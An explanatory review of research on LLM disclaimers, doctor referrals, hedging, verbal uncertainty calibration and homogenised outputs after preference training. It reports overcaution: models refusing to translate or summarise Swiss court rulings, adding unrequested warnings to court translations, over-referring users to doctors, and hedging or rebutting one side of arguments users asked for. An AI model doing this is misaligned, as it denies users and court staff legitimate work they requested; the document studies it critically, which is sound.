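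For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure seems to leave out Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers for 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. With Gemini included, a plain average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

Other studies found far more disclaimers. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, 82.8% of text answers about low back pain had a disclaimer, including every text answer from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays, while Sharma and colleagues found almost none in the late 2024 versions of GPT-4o. The hip study defined disclaimers much as Sharma and colleagues did, so different prompts or model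 versions probably explain most of the gap. Disclaimers may have nearly disappeared from answers to short questions like web searches, but not from medical answers in general.

If disclaimers protect the speaker from blame, they should be most common where a mistake could do the most harm. The image results fit this fairly well, since models gave more disclaimers for high-risk images than for low-risk ones, and GPT-4 Turbo's rate rose from 34% for all mammograms to 52% for the most suspicious ones. In the text results, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines, even though a mistake about a drug interaction can kill somebody. That looks more like a pattern learned for one topic than a response to risk.

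### Referrals to a doctor

Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gives almost the opposite impression. The study put 227 real questions from an online medical service to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, and rated the 908 answers from 1 to 5. An answer scored 1 for no disclaimer or referral, 2 for a general disclaimer, 3 for advice to see a doctor if symptoms persisted or got worse, 4 for plain advice to see one, and 5 for advice to get help urgently.

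About 97% of the answers contained a referral, and fewer than 1% had neither a referral nor a disclaimer. The advice appropriately became more urgent as the symptoms became more serious. But two raters judged that 77 of the questions needed only online advice at first, and GPT-4o, Claude and Grok still told most of those users to see a doctor.

The high rate is less surprising because all the questions Reis chose came from people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone in person about them. The scale also records only the strongest advice in an answer, so "I'm not a doctor, but you should see one" scores 4 and the disclaimer is not counted. Both studies could be right if models had mostly stopped mentioning their lack of qualifications but still told people to see doctors.

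*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted referrals and disclaimers separately. Across 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models, 85% recommended a professional and 11% contained a disclaimer. The models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, but in 66% of answers to clinicians with the same cases. Adjusting to the reader makes sense, since psychiatrists seldom need this advice, but 66% still seems high.

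A model can answer a medical question and refer the patient to a doctor in the same response, instead of only referring the patient: "It's probably eczema, try a plain moisturiser, and see your GP if it spreads." *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers, has separate scales for how far a referral replaces the answer and how many disclaimers surround it. Reis did not measure how far referrals replaced answers, so the 97% figure doesn't show how many patients also got a useful answer.

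### Warnings in criminal-court documents

Lawyers and court staff often work with material that would be alarming in other settings. For *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues took 100 of the most disturbing passages from public rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. They used 5,200 prompts to ask five open models to translate or summarise the passages in German, French, Italian and English.

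Three AI judges then checked for refusals and for added warnings about the content. Wuhrmann and colleagues call these warnings disclaimers, but they differ from disclaimers such as "I'm not a lawyer". In one example, Gemma calls a passage "a horrific act of sexual abuse", summarises it correctly, and then adds a note for distressed readers.

| Model | Refused summaries | Refused translations | Summaries with a warning | Translations with a warning |
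|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemma would score almost perfectly on a test that counted only refusals, even though it added a warning to more than a quarter of its translations. The warnings don't change the facts, but a translator who inserted an opinion into a court document would be doing the job badly. Court staff could also read such a comment as an attempt to influence their view of the case.

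We can learn little from these rates about how the models would handle a court's ordinary paperwork, because the researchers deliberately chose extreme passages, 89% of them in a category covering sexual content and minors. They also tested only translation and summarising, so we can't infer how the models would advise a tenant.

Wuhrmann and colleagues also changed Llama's system prompt, the standing instructions given before the user's message. One sentence identifying Llama as an assistant at the court halved its refusals and reduced its warnings. A much longer prompt, which said that the work could involve violent or explicit material and told the model not to refuse, soften or add warnings, mainly reduced warnings and had only a moderate effect on refusals. The mention of explicit material may have triggered some refusals, but the researchers used only 500 of their prompts in this test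 and want a larger one.

Llama's training was the same in every condition. Information about who was asking was enough to reduce its caution, as with the clinicians in *Curbside Chatbots*. Without information about the user, a model may be writing for the most vulnerable person who could plausibly have sent the message.

### Hedging one side of a political argument

A model may withhold a verdict on abortion or immigration because its developer chose that policy, as Anthropic did in its written aims for Claude. A better test of neutrality is whether the model gives equal help to users who ask it to argue for either side.

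In *Clash of Languages* (2026), Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues asked 11 models to write passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, arguing for a position, against it or from a neutral point of view. Gemini 3 Flash then rated how much the passages for and against each position hedged, from 1 for no hedging to 5. The rating counted counterarguments and caveats as well as expressions of doubt.

Passages against the position scored 0.43 points higher on average. They scored higher in every model and every language, with the gap ranging from 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.88 for Aya-Expanse-32B. A user who asked for an editorial against environmental policies would therefore tend to get a more qualified piece than a user who asked for one in favour.

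The positions included "environmental policies" and "gender policies", but also "security measures", "defense operations" and "national identity", so the gap is not simply a preference for the political left. Hardly anybody opposes some of the others outright, such as "medical services" and "school systems", so an honest writer might also struggle to argue against them without caveats. The researchers did not ask people to write the same passages, so we can't tell how much of the gap would also appear in human writing.

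A second rating measured whether the model had helped both sides equally. The model favoured the supporting side in 13.4% of pairs and the opposing side in 1.2%, and the imbalance was largest for gender, immigration and climate change. Some of the opposing passages did more than soften the arguments the user had asked for. They listed the arguments and then rebutted each one, although the user had asked for only one side of the debate.

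Training a model to avoid offence could produce this pattern on gender and immigration. It is a less natural explanation on climate change, where a concern for accuracy might also produce the pattern. Safety training might also explain the differences between languages. The hedging gap in English was about 1.6 times the average, and the three models that added warnings to court translations did so most often when writing English. Wuhrmann and colleagues suspect that developers apply safety training unevenly across languages. But neither study included a base model or a helpful-only model, so the idea remains untested.

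The size of the political gap is also uncertain. Gemini rated 86% of a sample of pairs as even-handed, while another AI judge rated 97% as even-handed. The researchers did not compare either judge's hedging ratings with human ratings.

### Moral dilemmas with and without options

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models choices between two patients who needed the same kidney and differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. In one version, the models could flip a coin instead of picking a patient. A model that always avoided commitment should choose the coin flip.

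People chose the coin much more often than any of the models did, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most indecisive model. When the researchers replaced the coin with other ways to avoid choosing, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", the models still rarely used them.

Even without a coin, the models' answers varied less than people's. About 17% of human choices went against the majority for that case, compared with 0.2% to 6% of repeated answers, depending on the model. A group of people will disagree more than one model asked many times, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the coin result. The two results together make the models look decisive, perhaps too decisive for questions on which reasonable people disagree.

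Training made four smaller models express indecision more often but did not teach them when to do so. Dickerson and colleagues trained the models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. None of the four had expressed indecision before, but afterwards they often did, by choosing to flip a coin. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. A developer who wanted a humbler model could end up with one that hedges in the wrong places.

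*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,000 long, messy dilemmas written in Chinese. In one, a pesticide dealer faces a government ban, a furious father and competitors who threaten a boycott. Eight models said in their own words what they would do and why, and AI judges matched each answer to one or more of four possible courses of action.

Only 0.5% to 1.5% of each model's answers matched none of the options. The researchers read 100 of these and found that 62% referred the matter to official channels, such as the police or the courts, while 38% offered moral statements with no practical steps. These answers resemble the evasive advice that users complain about, though calling the police can also be the right thing to do.

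The scores for the remaining answers suggest a more common weakness, which is that an answer can commit to a course of action but say too little about how to carry it out. The models covered about 63% of the points that annotators had listed about responsibility and justification, but only about 52% of those about whether a plan was feasible.

### Why the format changes the impression

Suppose a tenant asks whether he should tell the landlord that his flatmate burned the carpet. If a model has to pick "yes", "no" or "flip a coin", it will probably choose "yes". If it can answer in its own words, the same model might suggest talking to the flatmate first, mention the lease and add that the decision is the tenant's. The second answer looks noncommittal next to the first, though both may reflect the same view.

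Fixed options leave no room for conditions, compromises or third courses of action, and they usually come with an instruction to choose one. Free text allows all of these, so answers can include both useful qualifications and padding. Scoring can widen the difference between the two formats. Hao and colleagues let an answer match several options, so a model that recommended two plans at once would still count as having answered.

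*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) measured how much a forced choice can hide. It gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, including one about a repairman who could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal, such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and then explain why. The usual scoring method counts disagreement with "He should not rob the store" as support for robbery.

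Two people read the reasoning in 198 of the responses. Of the 102 that the usual method counted as support for the action, 25 opposed it and another 14 also did not support it, mostly because they were uncertain or refused to answer. Using a language model to read the responses didn't solve the problem, because the first model tested never used the categories for uncertainty and refusal. The error rate could be lower elsewhere, since the sample deliberately included many negatively worded proposals, which cause the most trouble.

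Forced-choice tests are weak evidence that a model takes a position in conversation. Free-text answers are closer to what users see, but a fair comparison would give people and models the same dilemmas in both formats.

### Asking for a straight answer

The wording of a question also affects how much models hedge. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high-school student's experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, tested three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered 50 factual and 50 subjective questions in three wordings, for 900 answers in total. GPT-4o-mini rated the hedging in each answer from 0 (none) to 4 (avoids commitment).

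| Wording | Factual questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invites caveats and nuance | 0.81 | 2.38 |
| Question only | 0.07 | 1.59 |
| Demands a straight answer with no qualifiers | 0.00 | 0.43 |

The first and last rows differ partly because one prompt asks for caveats and the other forbids them. In the middle row, the models had no special instruction and hedged roughly as a sensible person would, hardly at all on questions such as who wrote *Hamlet* and moderately on questions such as whether remote work is better than office work.

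The models could evidently give firm answers when told to, but those answers weren't always better. When asked this way whether eating meat is ethical, Claude said no, then added that leaving out the qualifiers had been misleading.

The student acknowledges most of the experiment's limits. Each model answered each prompt once, and one of the three models also served as the judge. In a sample of 100 answers, a human rater gave the same score as the judge on only 67, although 92 were within one point. The large effects are probably real, but small differences between the models may not be.

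### What the decline says about safety training

OpenAI and Anthropic kept training their models to avoid harm throughout the period Sharma and colleagues studied, yet the two companies' models almost stopped giving medical disclaimers in that test. Harmlessness training therefore does not inevitably lead to disclaimers.

Harmlessness training may still have introduced the disclaimers. Meta's safety data for Llama 2 covered unqualified medical and legal advice, and a model could plausibly learn to say "I'm not a doctor" from such data. The phrase could later have disappeared while the rest of the safety training stayed in place, much as apologies disappeared from OpenAI's and Anthropic's refusals.

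Sharma and colleagues could not identify why disclaimers declined, because companies don't publish the relevant details. They found that models which read the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. But newer models tend to be more accurate, so anything else that changed over the same years could produce that correlation. O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who suggests that companies may be dropping disclaimers to win users' trust. Disclaimers could also disappear by accident, as when Han's style training shortened a model's answers and removed its warnings to investors.

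Current models also differ widely in how often they give disclaimers, which suggests that harmlessness training does not have a uniform effect. In *Curbside Chatbots*, 21 of the 41 models gave disclaimers in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave them in 91%. There was no clear pattern by company or generation. Specific choices made in developing each model would explain these differences better than harmlessness training itself. Researchers could use Sharma and colleagues' 500 questions to compare a harmlessness-trained model directly with a helpful-only one, provided they counted disclaimers, referrals and useful advice separately.

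### Whether users lost anything

Sharma and colleagues regard the decline as dangerous. Models now write fluently and confidently about medicine, so a reader may assume that somebody qualified has checked the advice. A short disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor" corrects that assumption. Users who complain about disclaimers have probably read hundreds of them, but they are new to a worried parent using a chatbot for the first time.

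The evidence on whether disclaimers change behaviour is mixed. Reis cites one experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional, and other research in which disclaimers had little effect. Disclaimers may also be a poor guide to which answers are dangerous. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented cases and found that DeepSeek's disclaimers were almost unrelated to how often its answers were potentially harmful.

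Warnings can make bad advice look responsible without making it safe. *MedPRESS* (2026), which tests how models respond when patients push for unsafe advice, found that many unsafe answers mentioned risks or recommended professional care but still gave the patient a way to go ahead.

The strongest argument for keeping disclaimers comes from answers about medical images. In the back-pain study, ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 gave disclaimers in at least 84% of their text answers but in none of their answers about images. If models read scans less reliably than they answer written questions, patients most needed disclaimers in the answers that lacked them.

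Sharma and colleagues did not count specific warnings, such as "If the headache came on suddenly and is the worst you've ever had, call an ambulance", so their figures don't show whether these declined as well. In Reis's study, only 4 of the 160 answers to the most urgent questions lacked clear advice to see a doctor. These models still gave the advice most likely to save a life, even if they no longer mentioned that they weren't doctors.

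## Whether the hedges tell the reader anything

"I'm not a doctor" is true of every answer a model gives, so it doesn't help the reader tell which answers are less reliable. An epistemic hedge such as "probably" should help with this, and it is useful only if claims that carry it are wrong more often than claims that don't.

### A test with 100 answers

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and hedges 40 of its answers. The table shows two ways the hedges could be divided between right and wrong answers.

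| | Hedges spread evenly | Hedges mostly on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 28 right, 12 wrong | 15 right, 25 wrong |
| Plain answers | 42 right, 18 wrong | 55 right, 5 wrong |
| Accuracy with a hedge | 70% | 37.5% |
| Accuracy without a hedge | 70% | 92% |

Suppose a model hedges 40 of its answers and gets 30 wrong. If the hedges are spread evenly, they don't help a reader decide which answers to trust. But if they fall mostly on errors, a reader who checks only the hedged answers will catch 25 of the 30 mistakes. The number of hedges is 40 in both cases, so we can't tell from the corpus studies which kind of hedging a model does.

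Researchers often summarise this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less sure than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the evenly spread hedges and about 0.81 for the others.

### How well hedges predict errors

Real models mostly have an AUROC close to 0.5. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open models 142 factual questions without asking them to say how sure they were. Hedged answers were right 36% of the time and unhedged ones 60%, so the hedges carried some information. But the models hedged only a quarter of their wrong answers, and the AUROC was 0.56.

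The researchers also asked each question with a key detail removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification about a third of the time. They answered the rest, and got 52% of those wrong. They hedged 27% of these wrong answers, compared with 22% of their wrong answers to the complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The models mentioned the missing detail or stated what they had assumed in only about 6% of their answers to the incomplete questions.

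The incomplete questions make the overall error rate higher than normal. The researchers also counted answers with "likely" or "generally" as unhedged, so these figures slightly understate how much doubt the answers expressed.

In specialist subjects, hedges can be useless as a sign of error. *MRI-Eval* (2026) tested four models on MRI physics and scanner operation. Across 5,460 free-text answers, hedging had no reliable relationship with whether the answer was wrong.

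*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports a better result for a system that labels part of each answer as what the model believes, "as far as I know".

| Wording | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| No such wording | 58.7% | 61.1% |

Here, when an answer expresses a level of confidence, the wording is a good guide to accuracy. But Qwen gave no indication of confidence in 67% of its answers, and Llama in 29%. By contrast, after preference training, the picture-describing model that Liang and colleagues studied hedged in every answer on one benchmark, so a reader had no plain answers to compare with the hedged ones.

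### Whether the words match the model's own confidence

A model could hedge honestly and still fail this test, because it may be sure of things that are false. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, therefore compared wording with the model's own confidence instead of with the truth. They asked each question another 20 times and took confidence to be the share of the new answers that didn't contradict the original one. For an answer with one claim, the score is

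faithfulness = 1 − |how sure the answer sounds − how confident the model is|

Suppose a model says that a bridge opened in 1931, and 14 of its 20 further answers agree, so its confidence is 0.7. The middle column gives invented values for how sure each wording sounds.

| Answer | How sure it sounds | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1931." | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| "It probably opened in 1931." | 0.7 | **1.0** |
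| "I'm really not sure, possibly 1931." | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The score penalises needless hedges as well as missing ones. The researchers averaged it so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that always sounds certain then gets 0.5, since its score on each answer equals its confidence in that answer.

With an ordinary prompt, the GPT and Gemini models of the time scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because they almost never hedged. Telling them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, but most stayed below 0.60. With that instruction, the models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and didn't hedge others that they kept changing.

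This method can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. If all 20 further answers repeat the same wrong date, stating that date without a hedge gets a perfect score. Wording that is faithful to the model's confidence therefore helps the reader only as far as that confidence matches the model's accuracy.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedges consistently but in their own way, so that "perhaps" might mean 80% to one of them. For each hedge, they calculated a model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. These averages shifted from one set of questions to another, and different hedges often had similar averages.

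The models' rankings of hedges were fairly stable, but mainly because the researchers counted "no hedge" as a category. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings on different sets of questions was 0.88 with that category and 0.27 without it. A reader can therefore learn something from whether such a model hedges, but much less from which hedge it uses. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, since its ranking was just as stable without the "no hedge" category.

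Post-training has mixed effects on how reliable a model's confidence is. Terranova and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of open models. Tuning generally made the models' internal probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but those probabilities then matched less closely how often the answers were right. The models' stated confidence became better calibrated, which counts against the simple view that post-training ruins honest hedging. They attribute this improvement to tuned models being better at following instructions and producing the required format. They did not isolate the effect of safety data.

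Some of the stated confidence was also too low. Models sometimes gave confidence below 25% on four-option questions, where a blind guess would be right 25% of the time.

### Training models to hedge in the right places

Reward models often penalise doubt, so ordinary preference training is unlikely to fix this. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained for it directly:

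1. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from a tuned model.
2. They measured how far each answer agreed with the other nine.
3. They had another model work a matching hedge into the answer, such as "possible" for agreement between 40% and 55%, "likely" for 55% to 70%, or "very likely" for 80% to 90%.
4. They fine-tuned the original model on the rewritten answers.

Training raised Yona and colleagues' score from 0.52 to 0.78 for the 13B version of OLMo 2, whereas asking the untrained model to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur had also reported well-calibrated hedges after fine-tuning a model on its own confidence, particularly for answers with a single claim, in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of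 Uncertainty* (2024).

OLMo 2 had already been through post-training, and the fine-tuning took about two and a half hours on one processor, so whatever post-training had done to its hedging was fairly easy to change. But nearly all the answers in the experiment made one short factual claim. Advice to a tenant contains several claims that depend on each other, and a hedge on one of them may not help him judge how far to trust the rest.

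A faithful hedge can also sound strange. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This accurately reports the model's low confidence, but "I don't know" would be more useful.

### What readers take the words to mean

Even a carefully chosen hedge is imprecise to the reader. Terranova and colleagues' annotators gave the lowest and highest probability they thought each wording could mean. The gap averaged 22 percentage points among Italian speakers, 23 among English speakers and 29 among Hindi speakers. The bands for "possible" and "likely" in Eikema and colleagues' scale are only 15 points wide, so the scale makes finer distinctions than many readers will notice. A few clearly different hedges would probably serve those readers just as well.

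In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) account for this vagueness by treating a hedge as a spread of possible interpretations. They adjust the average towards the model's actual accuracy, then rewrite the answer with hedges that have a similar spread. This improved calibration by up to 58%, but the readers were language models, so we don't know whether people would benefit as much.

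Models also have trouble putting uncertainty into words when they are given the probabilities. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on simulated forecasts, each made up of 100 estimates of an event's probability. The models had to pick one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the forecast was. If the estimates cluster tightly around 5%, for example, the event is very unlikely and the forecast is quite certain.

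The researchers scored how closely the order of a model's phrases matched the order of the numbers, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. The models kept choosing phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", whatever the data. When the researchers instead defined certainty by the variance of the forecast, GPT-5.4 scored 0.57. Giving the models summary statistics instead of the raw estimates didn't help, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the words.

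These middling phrases look like the noncommittal prose that users complain about. If harm avoidance caused them, we might expect the models to do worse on forecasts about cancer and floods than on restaurant recommendations. The researchers found that the stakes had no consistent effect on the scores. This is only weak evidence against the harmlessness explanation, because a model could have learned the habit on dangerous topics and applied it everywhere.

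### A study that links hedging to safety

A paediatric study seems to strongly support hedging. In *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations*, Zolfaghari (2026) gave three open models 300 worried parents' questions, of which half were real. An automatic system scored the answers for safety from 0 to 15. The number of hedging phrases in an answer correlated with its safety score at 0.68, and the paper concludes that expressing uncertainty is a robust safety mechanism.

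But the scoring directly rewarded hedging phrases, with up to 3 of the 15 points. The examples given, "I am not a doctor", "cannot diagnose" and "should consult", are mostly disclaimers and referrals rather than expressions of uncertainty. "Consult" could also earn the 5 points for referring the parent to a professional, so one phrase could score twice.

Answers with at least two hedging phrases averaged 12.1 points, and the others averaged 9.8. If each phrase earned one point, the first group got at least 2 points for hedging. The others got at most 1, and nearly always 0, because the models averaged only 0.04 to 0.22 such phrases per answer. By this estimate, the scoring rule accounts for nearly 2 of the 2.3 points between the groups.

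The remaining difference fits other results in the paper. All the answers with at least two hedging phrases referred the parent to a professional, and none gave an inappropriate diagnosis. Of the other answers, 94% made a referral and 9% gave an inappropriate diagnosis. All the models had instructions to hedge, to refer parents to a paediatrician and to avoid diagnoses, so a hedge may only be a sign that the model followed its instructions in that answer. Mistral-7B used the most hedging phrases of the three models but also gave the most inappropriate diagnoses, in 13% of its answers.

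The study didn't measure whether the advice was correct or what happened to any child, so it can't show that hedges warned parents about bad advice.

### Needless and missing hedges

To compare the harm of a needless hedge with that of a missing one, we need to know what people do when they see a hedge. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI model has to pick it out. One group could see the model's board, but the four groups in the table had to decide from the conversation alone whether to accept the move. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

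| What participants read | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the model's measured uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |

The original messages sounded confident and gave people no way to tell right moves from wrong ones. More specific messages helped a great deal, even without hedges, because participants could notice, for example, that the person in the recording had asked for a pink piece and the model had placed a blue one. Well-placed hedges helped further, but the researchers could place them only because they knew which moves were wrong.

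Hedges based on the model's uncertainty appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Compared with the description alone, they lowered acceptance of those wrong moves by about 16 percentage points and of those right moves by about 37. That works out to roughly 4.6 fewer wrong moves accepted and 4.8 fewer right ones, so the hedges did about as much harm as good. These differences were not statistically significant, and the participants judged recordings rather than playing, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

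They do show how the balance depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the cost of accepting a wrong answer and K the cost of rejecting a right one. With these effects, a hedge is worthwhile when

16 × p × L > 37 × (1 − p) × K

If the two mistakes do equal harm, the model should hedge only when its answer is at least 70% likely to be wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as the other mistake, the threshold falls to about 19%. A model should therefore hedge at a much lower chance of error when giving the maximum dose of a painkiller than when giving the year a film came out.

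A needless hedge also makes other hedges less useful. If the assistant in the first example hedged all 100 answers, a reader would have to check every one to find the 30 errors. Once a model hedges some of its answers, leaving out a hedge can also mislead readers, because they may take a plain answer as a sign of high confidence. In the puzzle study, participants accepted 62% of the wrong moves that the model's uncertainty had failed to flag, up from 56%, though the increase could be due to chance.

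For short factual questions, missing hedges are currently a larger problem than needless ones. Sadi and colleagues' models left three-quarters of their errors unhedged, and people in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game rarely looked up answers given without a hedge. Needless hedges may well be more common in personal advice, where "might help" often softens a suggestion without expressing doubt. Nobody has run the accuracy test on personal advice, partly because advice about a relationship seldom has a known correct answer.

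## Output homogenization and loss of content

An answer can be hedged appropriately and still be bland. People call a model's writing bland for at least three reasons. The model may give nearly the same answer each time someone asks a question, other companies' models may give that answer too, or the answer may contain little information. A user who asks once can notice only the lack of information, but most research on homogenization measures how much answers vary.

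*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines a model as having distributional pluralism if its answers vary in the same proportions as the views of some population, and Overton pluralism if a single answer sets out the whole range of reasonable views. A model can lose distributional pluralism while gaining Overton pluralism.

Suppose the tenant asks two assistants about his deposit three times each.

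| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | "Probably not. Faded paint is wear, so ask for an itemised list." | "Deposits can be a tricky area." |
| Second answer | "Probably not, since fading is ordinary wear. Ask him to itemise the deductions." | "Every tenancy is different." |
| Third answer | "He probably can't. Fading counts as wear, so request an itemised list." | "It may help to think about what you want from this." |
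| Different answers | 1 | 3 |
| Answers with a verdict, a reason and a next step | 3 | 0 |

A researcher who measured only variety would prefer Assistant B, although the tenant learns nothing from it.

The right amount of variety depends on the task. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort tasks by what should vary: the method in a maths problem, the plot in a story, the viewpoint in advice, and nothing in a question with one right answer. When they applied general techniques for increasing variety to this last kind of question, models gave about two different answers on average, at most one of which could be right.

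### How preference training narrows answers

A slight preference among raters can nearly eliminate a hedge, and it can do the same to a whole answer. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. A reward model that matches the raters will score A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

As with the hedge, training that fully maximised its objective would multiply the odds of A against B by exp(0.41/β), which is the same as (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). Since the starting odds were even,

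share of A = 0.6^(1/β) / (0.6^(1/β) + 0.4^(1/β))

Here 0.6 and 0.4 are the shares of raters who prefer each answer, and β is the weight of the KL penalty, which penalizes drift from the starting model. When β is 0.1, the exponent is 10, so the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives answer A 98% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove a general version of this result and note that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table assumes even starting odds.

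| Raters who prefer A | Share of A when β = 1 | Share of A when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% |

Even if the model originally gave A only 10% of the time, a 60% preference among raters would raise A's share to about 86% at β = 0.1.

The formula has no term for harm, so the narrowing would be the same whether raters preferred A because it is safer, clearer or longer. Harmlessness labels could narrow answers more if raters agreed on them more, but a 60% majority is already enough to nearly eliminate the other answer.

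Developers can make outputs more varied by changing the training objective. The KL penalty rewards both keeping to answers that were likely under the original model and spreading probability over many answers. Slocum and colleagues give each goal its own weight. A model trained with ordinary DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data kept using the same name and family relationship in its stories about a doctor. Slocum and colleagues' method made the stories more varied and harmed fluency less than raising the randomness of word choice did. The method in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) produced 35% more distinct words than a standard tuned Llama model and also improved quality.

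### Ten answers to the same question

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measures how much answers narrow in practice. Liu asked the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B the same 200 questions, ten times each. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A program then grouped similar answers into clusters.

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Average clusters per question | 9.26 | 3.58 |
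| Questions with a single cluster | 1% | 28.5% |

Liu writes that the base model's varied answers were "factually meaningful (not random text)" and that training suppressed this variety in favour of consistent, "safe" answers. That would be a loss for users, but Liu judged the answers by reading them and did not count how many were correct or useful.

The clusters are also a poor measure of meaning. The program put two answers in the same cluster if they shared enough pairs of letters, so "Faded paint is ordinary wear" and "He can't charge you for that" would probably count as different. The answers were also limited to about 40 tokens, or roughly 27 words. When Liu relaxed that limit for the tuned model on 50 of the questions, most of the apparent narrowing disappeared.

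| Maximum length in tokens | Average clusters | Questions with a single cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.02 | 32% |
| 100 | 7.46 | 10% |
| 200 | 8.30 | 8% |

Longer texts share fewer letter pairs for purely mechanical reasons, as Liu acknowledges, so the longer answers may still have meant much the same. A second method, which compares numerical representations of meaning, found a single cluster for 79% of the test's 790 questions, compared with 40% using letter pairs. The tuned model probably repeated itself, but we can't tell how much of the base model's extra variety was worth having.

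Liu's examples show why variety can be a bad sign on such questions. Asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, a tuned model said ten times that they pass harmlessly through the body, which is a complete and correct answer. Its answers varied more when it was asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, because it sometimes gave the historical "The Regulars are coming out" and sometimes the popular misquotation, "The British are coming!"

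Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, measured quality as well as diversity in answers to open-ended requests from real users. Ten answers from the base version of Llama-3-8B fell into 8.13 clusters on average, compared with 2.58 for the tuned version. But a reward model gave the base answers an average score of 1.28 and the tuned answers 7.62. Reward models learn to favour the style of tuned models, so these scores may exaggerate the difference in quality. Still, some of the lost variety presumably came from low-quality answers.

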